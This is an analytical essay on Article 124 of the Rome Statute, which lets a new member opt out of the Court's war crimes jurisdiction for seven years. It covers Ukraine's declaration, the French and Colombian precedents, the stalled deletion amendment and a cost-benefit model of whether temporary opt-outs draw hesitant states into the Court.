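| Accused and place of the crime | Nationals alone, full-bar reading | Nationals alone, own-consent reading | Nationals and territory as a package |
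|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian soldier in Ukraine | No | Yes, on Ukraine's consent as the territorial state | No |
| Russian soldier in Ukraine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ukrainian soldier in Russia | No | No | No |

Ukraine wants the first column of results. Dannenbaum considers it the least defensible, because the same Ukrainian consent would expose a Russian in Ukraine to trial but not a Ukrainian there. He thinks that if states can choose, the second column is more plausible, and the declaration would then protect only Ukrainians who acted entirely outside Ukraine. That protection may not cover a drone strike on a Russian refinery if the drone took off in Ukraine, because the Court claims jurisdiction when part of a crime takes place on a member's territory. Koval and Soldatenko make this point about strikes that Ukraine launched before it became a member, and the same reasoning applies now.

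Under the third column, Ukraine's declaration would give Russian soldiers a protection they did not have before, and the Court would lose jurisdiction over war crimes by both armies. Ukraine could withdraw the declaration at any time, but Dannenbaum warns that this would not restore jurisdiction over crimes committed while the declaration was in effect.

Even if the Court decided that Article 124 offers only the package, it could treat Ukraine's narrower version as a prohibited reservation, which would be void. Ukraine would then normally be a member without any opt-out, and the Court could try all three soldiers in the table. Ukraine could object that it never meant to join without the declaration, but a government that wants the Court to try Russian commanders is unlikely to argue that it is not a member. This result follows from general treaty law, and the Court would not have to rewrite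 Ukraine's declaration to protect people whom Ukraine never meant to protect.

### Ukraine's earlier acceptance of jurisdiction

All of this assumes that the Court's jurisdiction depends on Ukraine's membership, which may be wrong. Ukraine accepted the Court's jurisdiction twice under Article 12(3) before it became a member. Its first declaration, in 2014, covered three months of protests in Kyiv. The second, in 2015, covers crimes on Ukrainian territory from 20 February 2014 and has no end date. Parliament tried to confine it to senior Russian officials and the leaders of two separatist organisations, but the Court does not allow such limits. When the prosecutor opened his investigation in March 2022, he said it covered crimes by "any person" in any part of Ukraine. According to Syniuk, the Court had charged no Ukrainians by the time Ukraine became a member.

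Commentators largely agree that the earlier acceptance still covers crimes committed before 1 January 2025, whether the accused is Russian or Ukrainian, because Article 124 applies only "after the entry into force" of the Statute for the declaring state. Zimmermann shares this view, but Koval and Soldatenko report that he acknowledges one could also read the clause as excluding all war crimes jurisdiction during the seven years, whenever the crimes took place.

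The dispute is about later crimes. Mark Klamberg, a scholar of international law whom Heller quotes, holds that a state cannot recall its acceptance of jurisdiction over a situation, even by joining the Court. The Court would then keep full jurisdiction over war crimes in Ukraine despite the new declaration. Heller disagrees. He doubts that the drafters meant an open-ended acceptance to last forever, because states would then accept jurisdiction only for short periods, and the prosecutor would have to begin a new examination each time. He suggests that the judges might borrow the rule for members that leave the Court. Ukraine could then end its acceptance by giving a year's notice, and the Court would keep jurisdiction over everything that happened before the notice expired.

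Gureghian Hall agrees with Heller that a state can revoke its acceptance. He argues that it would be absurd to tie a non-member to the Court more tightly than a member, which can leave under Article 127. He also cites the International Court of Justice, which held in *Nicaragua* that a state must give reasonable notice before withdrawing an indefinite declaration. But Ukraine had not revoked its acceptance when he wrote in November 2024, so he concludes that it remained fully in force. He also thinks Article 124 does not affect that acceptance, because the article makes exceptions to paragraphs 1 and 2 of Article 12 but not to paragraph 3.

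Heller's view that the new declaration can modify the old acceptance depends on Ukraine formally withdrawing that acceptance. Unless it does so, Heller's and Gureghian Hall's arguments, like Klamberg's, leave the Court with jurisdiction over war crimes by either army on Ukrainian soil. Heller and Gureghian Hall disagree mainly about what Ukraine could achieve by giving notice of such a withdrawal.

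The Ukrainian government, by contrast, regards acceptance by non-members and declarations by new members as separate regimes that do not overlap, which suggests that the old acceptance lapsed when Ukraine joined. Article 12(3) of the Statute gives this view some support because it refers only to states that are not parties. Gureghian Hall's argument, which relies on Article 124 not mentioning paragraph 3, is also less conclusive than it looks, because an acceptance under paragraph 3 works by satisfying the test in paragraph 2, and Article 124 does make an exception to paragraph 2.

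Ukraine's legislation makes its position harder to defend. Syniuk points out that the ratification law confirms Ukraine's acceptance under Article 12(3) of jurisdiction over genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes from 21 November 2013, with no end date. She suggests that parliament may have meant to confirm the acceptance only for the years before membership, but the law contains no such limit. The government's theory could also weaken its case against Russia. If the acceptance has lapsed, the Court's jurisdiction over Russian war crimes since 2025 rests on Ukraine's membership alone, and the package reading of "or" could remove that jurisdiction.

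Dannenbaum also objects that the Court might find no transition left for the declaration to ease, since Article 124 is titled "Transitional Provision" and Ukraine had already accepted jurisdiction over war crimes on its territory for a decade. Koval and Soldatenko answer, in a reading closer to the text, that the article defines the transition as becoming a party. They add that denying the opt-out to states that had previously accepted jurisdiction would give those states less reason to join.

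Even if the earlier acceptance continues in full, the declaration still benefits Ukraine. The acceptance covers only Ukrainian territory and, as Klamberg reads it, only the war with Russia. It does not cover a Ukrainian soldier accused of a war crime committed entirely inside Russia, for example during the 2024 incursion into the Kursk region. Ukraine's membership would have exposed the soldier to trial for such acts committed from 2025 onwards, but the declaration, if valid, prevents that on every reading.

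There is no known ruling by the Court on these questions, no known statement by the prosecutor on the declaration's effect, and no known objection from another member or withdrawal by Ukraine. In October 2026 Ukraine publicly restated its support for the Court as a member state, according to *Україна підтримала Міжнародний кримінальний суд на тлі санкційного тиску США* (2026), from the news outlet RBC-Ukraine. Earlier cases offer little guidance because, although Côte d'Ivoire and Palestine also accepted the Court's jurisdiction before they joined, neither then used Article 124.

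The issue would probably reach a Pre-Trial Chamber, according to the Asser Institute's *Is Ukraine finally breaking its 24 year International Criminal Court commitment phobia* (2024). The prosecutor might seek a warrant for a war crime committed after 2024, and the judges would then have to establish the basis of their jurisdiction. The suspect could well be Russian, and his lawyers would then have good reason to argue that Ukraine's declaration protects him. Syniuk expects the Court to find that it has full jurisdiction over crimes in Ukraine, either because Ukraine accepts jurisdiction over its territory or because the earlier acceptance remains in force. That seems the most likely outcome, since it would let the judges treat both armies alike without giving either immunity.

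### Wording that would have settled who is protected

The negotiators could have avoided the dispute over "or" with a few more words. The phrase "by its nationals, on its territory, or both" would have let each state choose. A sentence requiring every declaration to cover both would have ruled out Ukraine's version. With either text, Ukraine would have known before it ratified whether it could protect its own soldiers without also protecting Russia's.

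The drafters needed a separate sentence to settle whether a declaration also blocks jurisdiction based on another state's consent. They could have barred the Court completely by borrowing the words "shall not exercise its jurisdiction" from Article 121(5), or withheld only the declaring state's consent by adding that a declaration does not affect jurisdiction based on another state's acceptance. They could also have specified whether a new declaration replaces an earlier acceptance of jurisdiction.

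Drafters also need to consider whom each part of an exclusion protects. An exclusion for nationals alone could have met France's demand in Rome, if it also barred the Court from relying on the host country's consent. The words "or on its territory" also protected foreigners who commit war crimes in the declaring state, the people a state at war is most likely to want the Court's help against.

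## How a declaration ends, and why the clause itself is still available

Disputes about whom an Article 124 declaration protects are limited in time, because every declaration expires after seven years. Article 124 itself has no expiry date. Member states considered removing it in 2010 and adopted an amendment to delete it in 2015, but a state joining the Court now could still use it.

### The seven-year clock

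Under Article 126, the seven-year period for a state that joins now begins on the first day of the month after the sixtieth day following the deposit of its ratification. According to the Dutch government's database entry on the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court*, Ukraine deposited its ratification on 25 October 2024 and became a member on 1 January 2025. Its declaration will therefore expire at the end of 2031.

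A declaration expires after seven years, even if the state is still at war, has not yet passed the laws it needs, or has seen too little of the Court's work to judge it. Colombia was still fighting guerrillas when its declaration expired, giving the Court jurisdiction over war crimes there.

Article 124 itself sets the limit, so a government that leaves the period out of its declaration still gets seven years and no more. The French declaration mentioned no period, and Colombia's referred only to "the conditions established" in the article. Ukraine's specifies the seven years.

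A state cannot renew its declaration, but the text leaves room for a member to leave the Court, rejoin and make a new one. No state is known to have tried this. The member would have to give a year's notice under Article 127, during which the Court would keep whatever jurisdiction it already had, and then wait at least two months after ratifying again. Judges might also regard the manoeuvre as an abuse of the opt-out clause, and most governments would find it simpler to stay out of the Court.

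### France's early withdrawal and Colombia's expiry

France withdrew its declaration before the seven years were over, but official sources disagree about the date. Rama Yade (2008), the French minister for human rights, announced in a speech that July that France had already withdrawn it. The justice ministry later replied to a written question from the deputy Michel Diefenbacher, *traité instituant une cour pénale internationale*, that the government had kept a promise it made to the Senate on 3 June 2008, and that the Court had been able to try war crimes within French jurisdiction since 15 June. But the United Nations' treaty record for the *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* states that France informed the Secretary-General of its decision on 13 August 2008, and gives no separate effective date.

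The August date is the safest. France had made the declaration through the depositary, and other members could not be expected to know of its withdrawal until the depositary did. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies the same principle to reservations, whose withdrawal takes effect for another state only when that state receives notice. The ministry may have counted from the government's own decision.

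No known case depends on those two months, but one could have. A French soldier accused of shooting a prisoner on 1 July 2008 would have relied on the UN date, and a statement by a French ministry would probably not have been enough to bring him before the Court.

The declaration would have expired on 30 June 2009 anyway, so withdrawing it early shortened it by only ten and a half months. France had not used the earlier years to prepare its own law, and Article 124 had not required it to. Diefenbacher complained that the French penal code did not recognise war crimes as such, so offenders the Court could not try would face only ordinary criminal charges. The ministry replied that French courts could already prosecute most of these acts under existing law. It added that on 10 June 2008 the Senate had passed a bill creating specific offences, but the National Assembly had not yet found time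 for it. Parliament adopted the law in July 2010, just over a year after the full seven years would have ended.

Colombia's declaration expired automatically, with no need for a parliamentary vote or a government notice. The Statute entered into force for Colombia on 1 November 2002, and the exemption ended on 31 October 2009, according to the Assembly of States Parties. The only lawful way for Colombia to keep the exemption would have been to leave the Court.

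### War crimes committed during the window

Article 124 does not settle whether the Court can try war crimes committed while a declaration was in force once that declaration has ended. The phrase "for a period of seven years" might describe how long the state's refusal lasts. If so, the state's general acceptance of jurisdiction would apply from the eighth year, and the Court could then try war crimes committed at any time since the state joined, because Article 11 gives it jurisdiction from that day. Alternatively, the phrase might describe which crimes the refusal covers. A war crime committed in the fifth year would then remain permanently outside the Court's jurisdiction, at least where the Court had no other basis for it.

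Two points support letting the Court try crimes committed under a declaration once the declaration has ended. Article 11 makes no exception for declarations, and such a trial would not punish anyone retroactively, because the conduct was already a crime under the Statute when it took place. But the Statute sets no time limit on prosecutions, so a declaration would then only postpone a soldier's trial, which would be worth very little to the states that asked for the opt-out. France is unlikely to have bargained in Rome for only a delay.

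A state might be able to accept the Court's jurisdiction retroactively for the period its Article 124 declaration covered. Uganda, which became a member in September 2002, later accepted the Court's jurisdiction back to 1 July of that year. But that acceptance covered the two months before its membership began, and no state is known to have done the same for a period covered by an Article 124 declaration.

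### The Prosecutor's examination of Colombia

The Office of the Prosecutor has had to take a position on this only in Colombia, where it opened a preliminary examination in June 2004, less than two years into the opt-out period. At this stage, which comes before any investigation, the prosecutor considers whether the Court has jurisdiction, whether the cases are grave enough and whether national courts are already dealing with them.

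In its interim report on Colombia, published in November 2012, the Office stated that the Court had jurisdiction over crimes against humanity committed since 1 November 2002, but only over war crimes committed since 1 November 2009. Colombia's declaration had expired three years before the report, so the Office was treating the earlier war crimes as permanently excluded. It used the same dates in later reports.

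The gravest allegations against the army concerned killings that Colombians call "false positives". Soldiers killed civilians, presented them as guerrillas killed in combat, and gained rewards or credit. In February 2021 the Special Jurisdiction for Peace, a tribunal Colombia set up after its 2016 peace agreement with the FARC guerrillas, put the number of victims at 6,402 or more between 2002 and 2008. Nearly all of these killings fell within the window.

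Each killing could have been a war crime. Since the declaration ruled out that charge, the Office had to ask whether the killings together amounted to crimes against humanity. These require a widespread or systematic attack on civilians in pursuit of a state or organisational policy. In 2012 the Office found a reasonable basis to believe that the killings met this test, and that the policy had existed at least at the level of certain brigades. By 2016 it had identified five potential cases involving units from five army divisions.

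The declaration made the Office's task harder, but the Office could still pursue the killings. The outcome was different for other conduct, as the table shows.

| Conduct in Colombia | 1 November 2002 to 31 October 2009 | From 1 November 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers killing civilians on a large scale, under a policy | Crime against humanity | Crime against humanity or war crime |
| A soldier killing one prisoner, outside any wider attack | Outside the Court's jurisdiction | War crime |
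| Guerrillas taking hostages | Crime against humanity of imprisonment, if part of an attack on civilians | The same, or the war crime of hostage-taking |
| Guerrillas recruiting children under 15 | No equivalent charge | War crime |

The last two rows concern armed groups fighting the state. Colombia had excluded war crimes committed by its nationals or on its territory, so its declaration covered the guerrillas as fully as the army. The declaration had the greatest effect on prosecutions for recruiting children, because the Statute lists that offence only as a war crime. A prosecutor could still have charged a commander who kept recruited children fighting after October 2009, but only for conduct after that date.

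Karim Khan, then the Court's prosecutor, closed the examination on 28 October 2021. He concluded that the Colombian authorities were not inactive, unwilling or unable to prosecute, and he signed an agreement with the government that allows his office to reconsider if circumstances change. A few months earlier, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace had accused army officers of war crimes and crimes against humanity over killings in the Catatumbo region in 2007 and 2008. Colombian judges could use the war crimes charge because the declaration had restricted only the Court in The Hague.

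This case offers more evidence than any other on whether a state's core obligations hold during a temporary opt-out, and the evidence is moderately encouraging. The Office began its work while the declaration was in force, and used its remaining jurisdiction to examine the most serious allegation against the army. It ended the examination because of proceedings in Colombian courts, long after the declaration had stopped covering new crimes.

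The evidence has limits. The Office never opened an investigation, so no judge reviewed its starting dates or findings, and a "reasonable basis to believe" is the lowest standard of proof in the Statute. The number of killings also made a charge of crimes against humanity possible. If peacekeepers had unlawfully killed a dozen people in unconnected incidents, the Office would probably have had nothing left to examine. Colombia also does not show that the end of a window deters crime, because reports of false positives fell sharply after a public scandal in 2008, a year before the Court gained jurisdiction over war crimes.

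### The aggression opt-out, which has no end date

The Statute's opt-out for the crime of aggression, in Article 15 *bis*(4), keeps a state exempt until it withdraws its declaration, whereas an Article 124 declaration expires on its own and the state then comes under the Court's full jurisdiction. A state that opts out of jurisdiction over aggression must consider withdrawing its declaration within three years, but it can decide against this without consequence.

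Kenya made such a declaration in 2015 and Guatemala in 2018. Their three-year periods ended in 2018 and 2021, and neither country is known to have withdrawn its declaration. Two cases are too few to prove much, but they fit the expectation that a duty to reconsider is far weaker than automatic expiry.

Most members have never needed the opt-out, so the low number of declarations does not show that states rarely want a permanent exemption. When members activated the Court's jurisdiction over aggression in 2017, with effect from July 2018, they resolved that the Court could not try aggression by nationals of a member that had not accepted the relevant amendments, unless the Security Council referred the situation. A hesitant government can therefore avoid that jurisdiction by not ratifying the amendments, which attracts less attention than a declaration.

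Ending the aggression opt-out would require another amendment. Costa Rica, Germany, Sierra Leone, Slovenia and Vanuatu proposed one in April 2025, according to the Global Challenges Foundation's *Reform of the ICC's jurisdiction over the crime of aggression*. The proposal would have replaced the opt-out and the exemption for non-members with rules much like those for the other three crimes. Members reviewed the subject in New York that July but did not adopt the proposal.

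### Attempts to remove Article 124

Article 124 itself has the same weakness, because states can keep making new declarations until members amend the Statute, even though each declaration ends without anyone's agreement. The negotiators in Rome required the first Review Conference to reconsider the article but did not specify what would happen if the conference could not agree.

Preparatory talks in 2009 produced no consensus. The words "shall be reviewed" oblige members to hold a review but leave its result open. The Nigerian and Brazilian diplomats read a great deal into them when they suggested, in a discussion paper that the Assembly of States Parties reprinted, that the drafters might have wanted to remove the article at the conference.

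The conference met in Kampala, Uganda, in June 2010. A working group considered whether to delete the article, keep it or redraft it, and one delegation proposed a sunset, a date after which the clause would expire. Some supporters of deletion were ready to accept this. Others opposed keeping the article even with a sunset, and a third group preferred to keep it. After informal consultations on 9 June, the conference left the article unchanged and agreed to return to it at the Assembly's fourteenth session, in 2015.

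If the drafters had written an end date into the clause in 1998, the clause would have expired without further action. By 2010, this seemingly natural compromise had lost its main advantage, because adding an end date required an amendment, with the same demanding procedure as deletion.

Some delegates in Kampala pointed to Article 40(5) of the Vienna Convention, under which a state that joins a treaty after an amendment has entered into force normally joins the amended version. Relying on this rule had some appeal because only future members can use Article 124, so existing members would lose nothing. However, the rule applies only once an amendment is in force, and the Rome Statute has its own rules on when that happens.

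Norway formally proposed deleting the clause in 2015, and the Secretary-General circulated the proposal on 30 July. Members adopted it on 26 November. By then both declarations had ended and no other state had made one, so hardly any government had a reason to oppose the change.

### Counting to seven-eighths

The amendment has been adopted, but under Article 121(4) it enters into force for all members only one year after seven-eighths of them have ratified or accepted it. Until then it binds no state, even those that have accepted it. The Statute has quicker procedures for other changes. Amendments to the list and definitions of crimes take effect separately for each state that accepts them, and purely institutional amendments need no ratification.

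In May 2026, the United Nations status record listed 27 acceptances. The United Nations gave notice of Poland's acceptance on 8 July 2026, bringing the total to 28. Twenty-five are from European states, and the others are from Seychelles, Timor-Leste and Uruguay. France accepted the deletion in 2018, but Colombia and Ukraine have not accepted it.

The Court has 125 members, and seven-eighths of 125 is 109.375, so the amendment needs 110 acceptances. The Global Challenges Foundation gives the figure as 109, but that is 87.2 per cent of the membership, and the amendment requires 87.5.

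Seven of the International Criminal Court's 125 members have begun to withdraw, according to The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026). Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, accuse the Court of selective justice. The other four, Venezuela, Chad, Nauru and Tajikistan, announced their withdrawals after the United States launched a campaign against the Court in July 2026. ABC News' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving* (2026) reports that Chad gave notice four days after an American official asked it by telephone to reconsider its membership.

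All seven still count until their year's notice runs out. None has accepted the deletion amendment, so their departure will bring it slightly closer to entry into force. The table covers the case where all seven leave, nobody else joins or leaves, and acceptances stay at 28.

| Stage | Members | Acceptances needed | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 125 | 110 | 82 |
| After Niger, Burkina Faso and Mali leave, by 24 June 2027 | 122 | 107 | 79 |
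| After Venezuela and Chad leave, by 27 July 2027 | 120 | 105 | 77 |
| After Nauru and Tajikistan also leave, later in 2027 | 118 | 104 | 76 |

Some of these departures may never happen. South Africa and Gambia cancelled their withdrawals in 2017, and in 2026 Hungary reversed its decision to leave (Human Rights Watch, *EU Should Build on Hungary's Recommitment to ICC*, 2026).

The effect would also differ if the departing states had accepted the amendment. Each departure lowers the number of acceptances required by seven-eighths of one. If the departing state's acceptance no longer counted, the number of acceptances would fall by one, and the amendment would be slightly further from entry into force. In any case, departures cannot replace ratifications, because the Court would have to shrink to 32 members for 28 acceptances to be enough.

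The calculation uses current membership because Article 121(4) sets no other date for the count. With the 123 members of November 2015, the requirement would be 108, which makes little practical difference.

The pace of acceptance matters much more. Norway was the first to accept, in July 2016, and the 28 acceptances since then amount to fewer than three a year. At that rate the remaining 82 would take about 29 years, and the amendment would enter into force in the mid-2050s. If all seven states left, the wait would be about two years shorter.

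Ratification has been slow probably more because of indifference than opposition. Lack of interest in the clause made its deletion easy to adopt, but it also gives states little reason to spend a government's and often a parliament's time on ratifying the amendment. The amendment would remove an option that no existing member can use and that, until 2024, no state had used for over twenty years.

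### Ukraine and a deletion that has not taken effect

Ukraine could still use the article because the deletion that members adopted by resolution in 2015 had not entered into force. When Ukraine ratified the Statute in October 2024, only 23 of the Court's 124 members had accepted the deletion, and 109 would have been needed. El Salvador, Kiribati and Armenia had also joined since the resolution, without making a declaration.

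A government adviser could easily miss the option, because the Court's misleading note on Article 124 has spread to other editions of the text, such as Public.Law's *Rome Statute*.

Ukraine's declaration also gives practical importance to a question that the two diplomats raised in their 2009 paper. They asked how deleting the clause would affect unexpired declarations made before the amendment entered into force. Members have not settled this question.

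If an amendment deleted the article that allows declarations, an existing declaration might end at once, because its legal basis would be gone, and the state's general acceptance of jurisdiction under Article 12(1) would then apply in full. Letting the declaration run its course seems fairer. The state joined on the understanding that it had seven years, and treaty changes do not normally undo what a party has validly done under the old text. The case for this is stronger because Article 121(4) binds even members that have not accepted the amendment. If the declaration ended abruptly, such a member's only remedy would be to leave the Court, which Article 121(6) allows with immediate effect if the member gives notice within a year of the amendment's entry into force.

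Ukraine is unlikely to face the problem. Its window closes at the end of 2031, so the deletion could shorten it only if the last required acceptance came by late 2030. That would take around twenty acceptances a year, about seven times the rate so far. The question is more likely to arise for a state that joins decades from now, shortly before the deletion takes effect. A sentence in the 2015 amendment stating whether existing declarations run their full term or end with the article would have settled it.

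## Whether a temporary opt-out brings reluctant states in

Member states accepted Article 124 in the hope that hesitant states would join under weaker jurisdiction and become full members after seven years. This requires a hesitant state to decide first to join and later to stay. A delay makes joining easier but does little to encourage the state to stay.

### What a delay is worth

Suppose that membership of a treaty gives a state a benefit of b a year, apart from one contested duty that imposes a burden of c a year. For a state joining the Court, b might include a vote on the judges and better standing with its allies, while c is mainly the risk that the Court will try its soldiers for war crimes. Without an opt-out, joining is worthwhile only if b is at least as large as c.

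With a window of T years, the benefit starts at once and the burden T years later. Governments give less weight to distant costs than to present ones, so let r be the yearly rate at which this one discounts the future. A permanent benefit of b a year is then worth b/r today, and a permanent burden of c a year that begins after T years costs (c/r) × e^(−rT). Joining pays if

b ≥ c × e^(−rT).

The largest burden the state would accept is therefore b × e^(rT). At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that is about 1.16b for a three-year opt-out, 1.42b for seven years and 1.65b for ten. The three extra years in the British proposal at Rome would have attracted only states whose burden lay between 1.42b and 1.65b, although that proposal also covered more crimes.

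If the benefit b is zero or negative, no window is long enough to attract a state, because delay reduces the burden without creating a benefit. But a government that cares little about the future is easy to attract. With a discount rate of 10 per cent and a seven-year window, it will accept a burden of about twice the benefit, and much of that burden will fall on its successors.

### The decision at the end of the window

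A state whose burden is 1.3b joins with a seven-year window, since 1.3 is less than 1.42. By the end of the seventh year it has received the early benefits and would keep them if it left. Each further year would bring a benefit of b and a burden of 1.3b, so the state leaves if it can do so freely. A government that foresees this might join even if the burden were ten times the benefit, because it intends to leave before bearing any of the burden.

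A state that leaves a treaty usually loses something, such as trust or aid. If that loss is a single amount L, the state stays as long as L is at least (c − b)/r, the present value of its future losses from staying. For the state in the example, that is six years' worth of benefits. For each window, the table gives the L needed to keep a state whose burden is the largest that the window makes acceptable.

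| Window | Largest acceptable burden at 5 per cent | Price of leaving needed to keep that state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00b | None |
| 3 years | 1.16b | 3.2 years of benefits |
| 7 years | 1.42b | 8.4 years of benefits |
| 10 years | 1.65b | 13.0 years of benefits |

A longer window thus attracts states that are harder to keep. The Rome Statute's rules do little to make leaving harder. A declaring state can give the required year's notice in its sixth year and leave as the window closes, though it would still have to cooperate in cases that began while it was a member.

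A temporary opt-out keeps a reluctant state in the treaty only if the state comes to think the burden of complying is smaller than it feared, the burden actually shrinks, or leaving would do it more harm than before.

Suppose the state does not know its burden, which is equally likely to be 0.4b or 2b. The average, 1.2b, exceeds b, so the state would refuse a permanent commitment that began at once. If it can join with the duty suspended and learn its burden before deciding whether to stay, it will join, and half the time it will stay. But a state can also learn about its burden by watching the court from outside. The opt-out adds membership in the meantime, and perhaps some influence over how the court develops.

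The ordinary right to withdraw also allows a trial period, since any member can join and later leave. But if the Court charges a soldier while his country is a member, he remains charged after it leaves. The opt-out removes that risk for war crimes, at least where the Court has no other basis for jurisdiction.

The burden can shrink if a war ends, or if the army trains more lawyers and the state's own courts become able to try its soldiers. Leaving can become harder as allies come to rely on the state's membership. Article 124 allows time for these changes but does not require them.

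### Theories of flexible treaties

Political scientists have mainly studied time limits on whole treaties rather than on opt-outs. Barbara Koremenos of the University of Michigan argues that states often choose a fixed term because they cannot predict how an agreement will affect them. In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos, 2019), she reports that more than half of a random sample of 234 agreements from 1925 to 2004 have an end date. She compares some agreements to experience goods, the economists' term for products whose quality buyers discover only by using them.

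Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to raise and stabilize coffee prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers, whose harvests were growing fast, wanted room to expand. A limited term let both sides accept quotas they could later renegotiate, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 per cent under the 1962 agreement to 30.8 per cent under the 1983 one. Koremenos also thinks it quite likely that the United States would have refused an agreement without an end date. It disliked cartels but wanted to support Latin American economies during the Cold War.

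The coffee agreement shows that a time limit can help bring in a reluctant major power, but its time limit worked the opposite way from Article 124's. The United States accepted a burden for a limited time, whereas a state that declares under Article 124 delays a burden for seven years. If the state dislikes what it has learned by then, it cannot renegotiate the terms and can only leave. European allies of the United States wanted the same sort of protection as the coffee producers when they demanded that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty run for an initial 25 years, as *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts.

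In *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), Koremenos describes a fixed term as insurance, which states want more when the future is less certain and they are more averse to risk. An Article 124 declaration insures a state only against the Court's early mistakes.

In Koremenos's earlier model, in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), states learn over time who gains from an agreement. Noise, meaning changes in outcomes that the agreement did not cause, makes learning harder and a limited term less valuable. It was a serious problem for anyone judging the Court in its first years. When France gave up its declaration in 2008, the Court had not yet begun its first trial. No French soldier had faced charges, but that could have been because the prosecutor was fair, because he was busy elsewhere or because the declaration was in force. A declaring state also learns only from what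 happens to others, since it has suspended the duty for itself. If every hesitant state did the same, there would be little to observe.

Temporary opt-outs can also be compared to escape clauses, which let a member suspend a promise for a while without breaking the treaty, as when a government raises a tariff to protect a struggling industry. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two countries that bargain over a trade agreement and then set tariffs repeatedly, without knowing how hard domestic firms will press for protection in future. An escape clause lets a government under unusual pressure raise its tariff, accept a penalty and return to cooperation. In the model, this makes an agreement easier to reach and helps it last longer.

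The effect of a temporary opt-out depends on the penalty for using it. A government under severe pressure will abandon the agreement altogether if the penalty is too high, but if it is too low, governments will opt out so often that the promise means little. World trade rules traditionally made a country that used the main escape clause compensate its partners or face retaliation. Governments often preferred anti-dumping duties, which served a similar purpose with a smaller penalty.

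An Article 124 declaration carries no formal penalty. A simple reading of Rosendorff and Milner's argument suggests that most states would make one, but only three have. One reason is that a state can use the article only once, when it joins, so no penalty is needed to prevent repeated use. Critics also impose an informal penalty, and most new members probably saw little need to opt out.

In their model, a government that accepts a penalty also shows that it means to comply later. Article 124 gives a state that makes a declaration no such way to show its intentions. Requiring the state to pass war crimes laws during the opt-out period would have provided one, and would also have reduced the state's exposure to the Court.

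Escape clauses also address a different doubt, the fear that something unexpected will happen. They remain available after a state has joined, whereas Article 124 covers only a member's first seven years. Article 124 therefore offers little to a government that fears a war it cannot foresee, since that war could begin in its tenth year of membership.

### France: a fear about peacekeepers

Few other governments seem to have shared the French concerns about peacekeepers that led to the clause. Marler quotes William Pace, who led the coalition of organisations campaigning for the Court, as saying that the "overwhelming majority" of countries contributing peacekeepers did not share them. Pace was partisan, but his claim is supported by the fact that no other troop-contributing state went on to cite peacekeepers in an Article 124 declaration.

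France would probably have joined before long even without Article 124. Britain offers the best comparison. It too was a permanent member of the Security Council with troops abroad, and it had proposed a ten-year exemption at Rome, but it ratified in 2001 without using the article. All fifteen countries then in the European Union had ratified by the time the Statute entered into force in July 2002, and France was the only one to use Article 124. If France had stayed out, it would have been the only EU member to do so.

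The clause may well have affected when France ratified. It did so in June 2000, before Britain, Germany or Spain, and its membership gave it influence while the Court was taking shape. A French judge, Claude Jorda, joined the Court's first bench in 2003, when French soldiers were still wholly or partly exempt from its jurisdiction over war crimes. In the model's terms, France received b for six years while postponing c.

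The evidence that France learned from its opt-out is weaker than Syniuk suggests. Syniuk writes that France withdrew its declaration after confirming that its fears were unfounded, but the declaration had less than a year left to run, and the Court had done too little by then to show much about how it would treat peacekeepers. France has nevertheless remained a member for more than seventeen years since its opt-out ended, which suggests that it does not now expect the burden of membership to exceed the benefit, even if it once did.

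### Colombia: a declaration few people knew about

Colombia deposited its ratification and its declaration on 5 August 2002, two days before President Andrés Pastrana handed over to Álvaro Uribe. The outgoing government reportedly consulted Uribe, but it did not tell the public. The foreign ministry defended the declaration in a statement on 2 September, saying that Congress had known of the possibility and had not objected. Colombia's ambassador to the United Nations conceded that Congress "probably didn't know" of the government's plans.

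Colombia gave no reason for its declaration, but Human Rights Watch, in *Colombia's ICC Declaration a "Prelude to Impunity"*, inferred from the circumstances that the government wanted more bargaining power in future peace talks. Colombia had also attached a statement that it considered itself free to grant amnesties or pardons for political crimes. José Miguel Vivanco, the organisation's Americas director, predicted an amnesty law and said the exemption would encourage worse abuses against civilians. He urged Uribe to withdraw the declaration immediately.

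If the inference is right, Colombia's needs differed from France's. Colombia wanted to be able to offer armed groups a deal without the Court disrupting it, and a temporary exemption suits that purpose if peace comes within seven years. Even then, the government could not promise commanders protection from prosecution by the Court, because the exemption did not cover crimes against humanity.

The secrecy of the declaration suggests that Colombia may have joined without it. If Congress did not know about the declaration, its approval of the treaty cannot have depended on it. The declaration also could not have reassured guerrillas or soldiers in the weeks when hardly anyone knew of it. Pastrana's government might still have refused to deposit the ratification without it, but nothing in the public record suggests that it would have. Of the three states that used the clause, Colombia probably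 needed it least.

Colombia also stayed in the treaty when its exemption ended in 2009, although the war continued. Either the benefits of membership outweighed the remaining burden, or leaving would have done the country too much harm. The prosecutor's preliminary examination of Colombia, open since 2004, probably made leaving harder, because it would have looked like an attempt to escape scrutiny.

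### Ukraine: a compromise with the military

The case for the clause is strongest in Ukraine. According to Syniuk, officials called the declaration a "compromise with the military" and said widespread disinformation about the Statute had made it necessary. Koval and Soldatenko call the declaration "instrumental" in winning enough support for ratification. Ukraine's leaders had long said they would ratify only after the war. In 2024 Iryna Mudra, a newly appointed deputy head of the president's office, and her team appear to have persuaded military officials and members of parliament to ratify sooner.

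The Ukrainian army feared prosecution partly because it had too few legal advisers to guide commanders on targeting decisions throughout a campaign. Officers also worried that Russian-backed groups would send the Court fabricated evidence. A warrant against a Ukrainian would be easier to enforce than one against a Russian, because Ukraine depends on countries that belong to the Court. Koval and Soldatenko add that fear of prosecution might make Ukrainian commanders more cautious than their opponents, but they accept that an exemption could also weaken the deterrent against real crimes.

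Ukraine signed the Statute in 2000 and ratified it 24 years later, but reluctance was only part of the reason for the delay. In 2001 the Constitutional Court found the Statute incompatible with the constitution, and the amendment that removed this obstacle took effect only in 2019. Article 124 was available throughout the next five years, but for most of that time it was not enough to persuade Ukraine to ratify. The war, closer ties with the European Union and a new team in the president's office seem to have made Ukraine more willing, and the opt-out seems to have removed the last serious objection.

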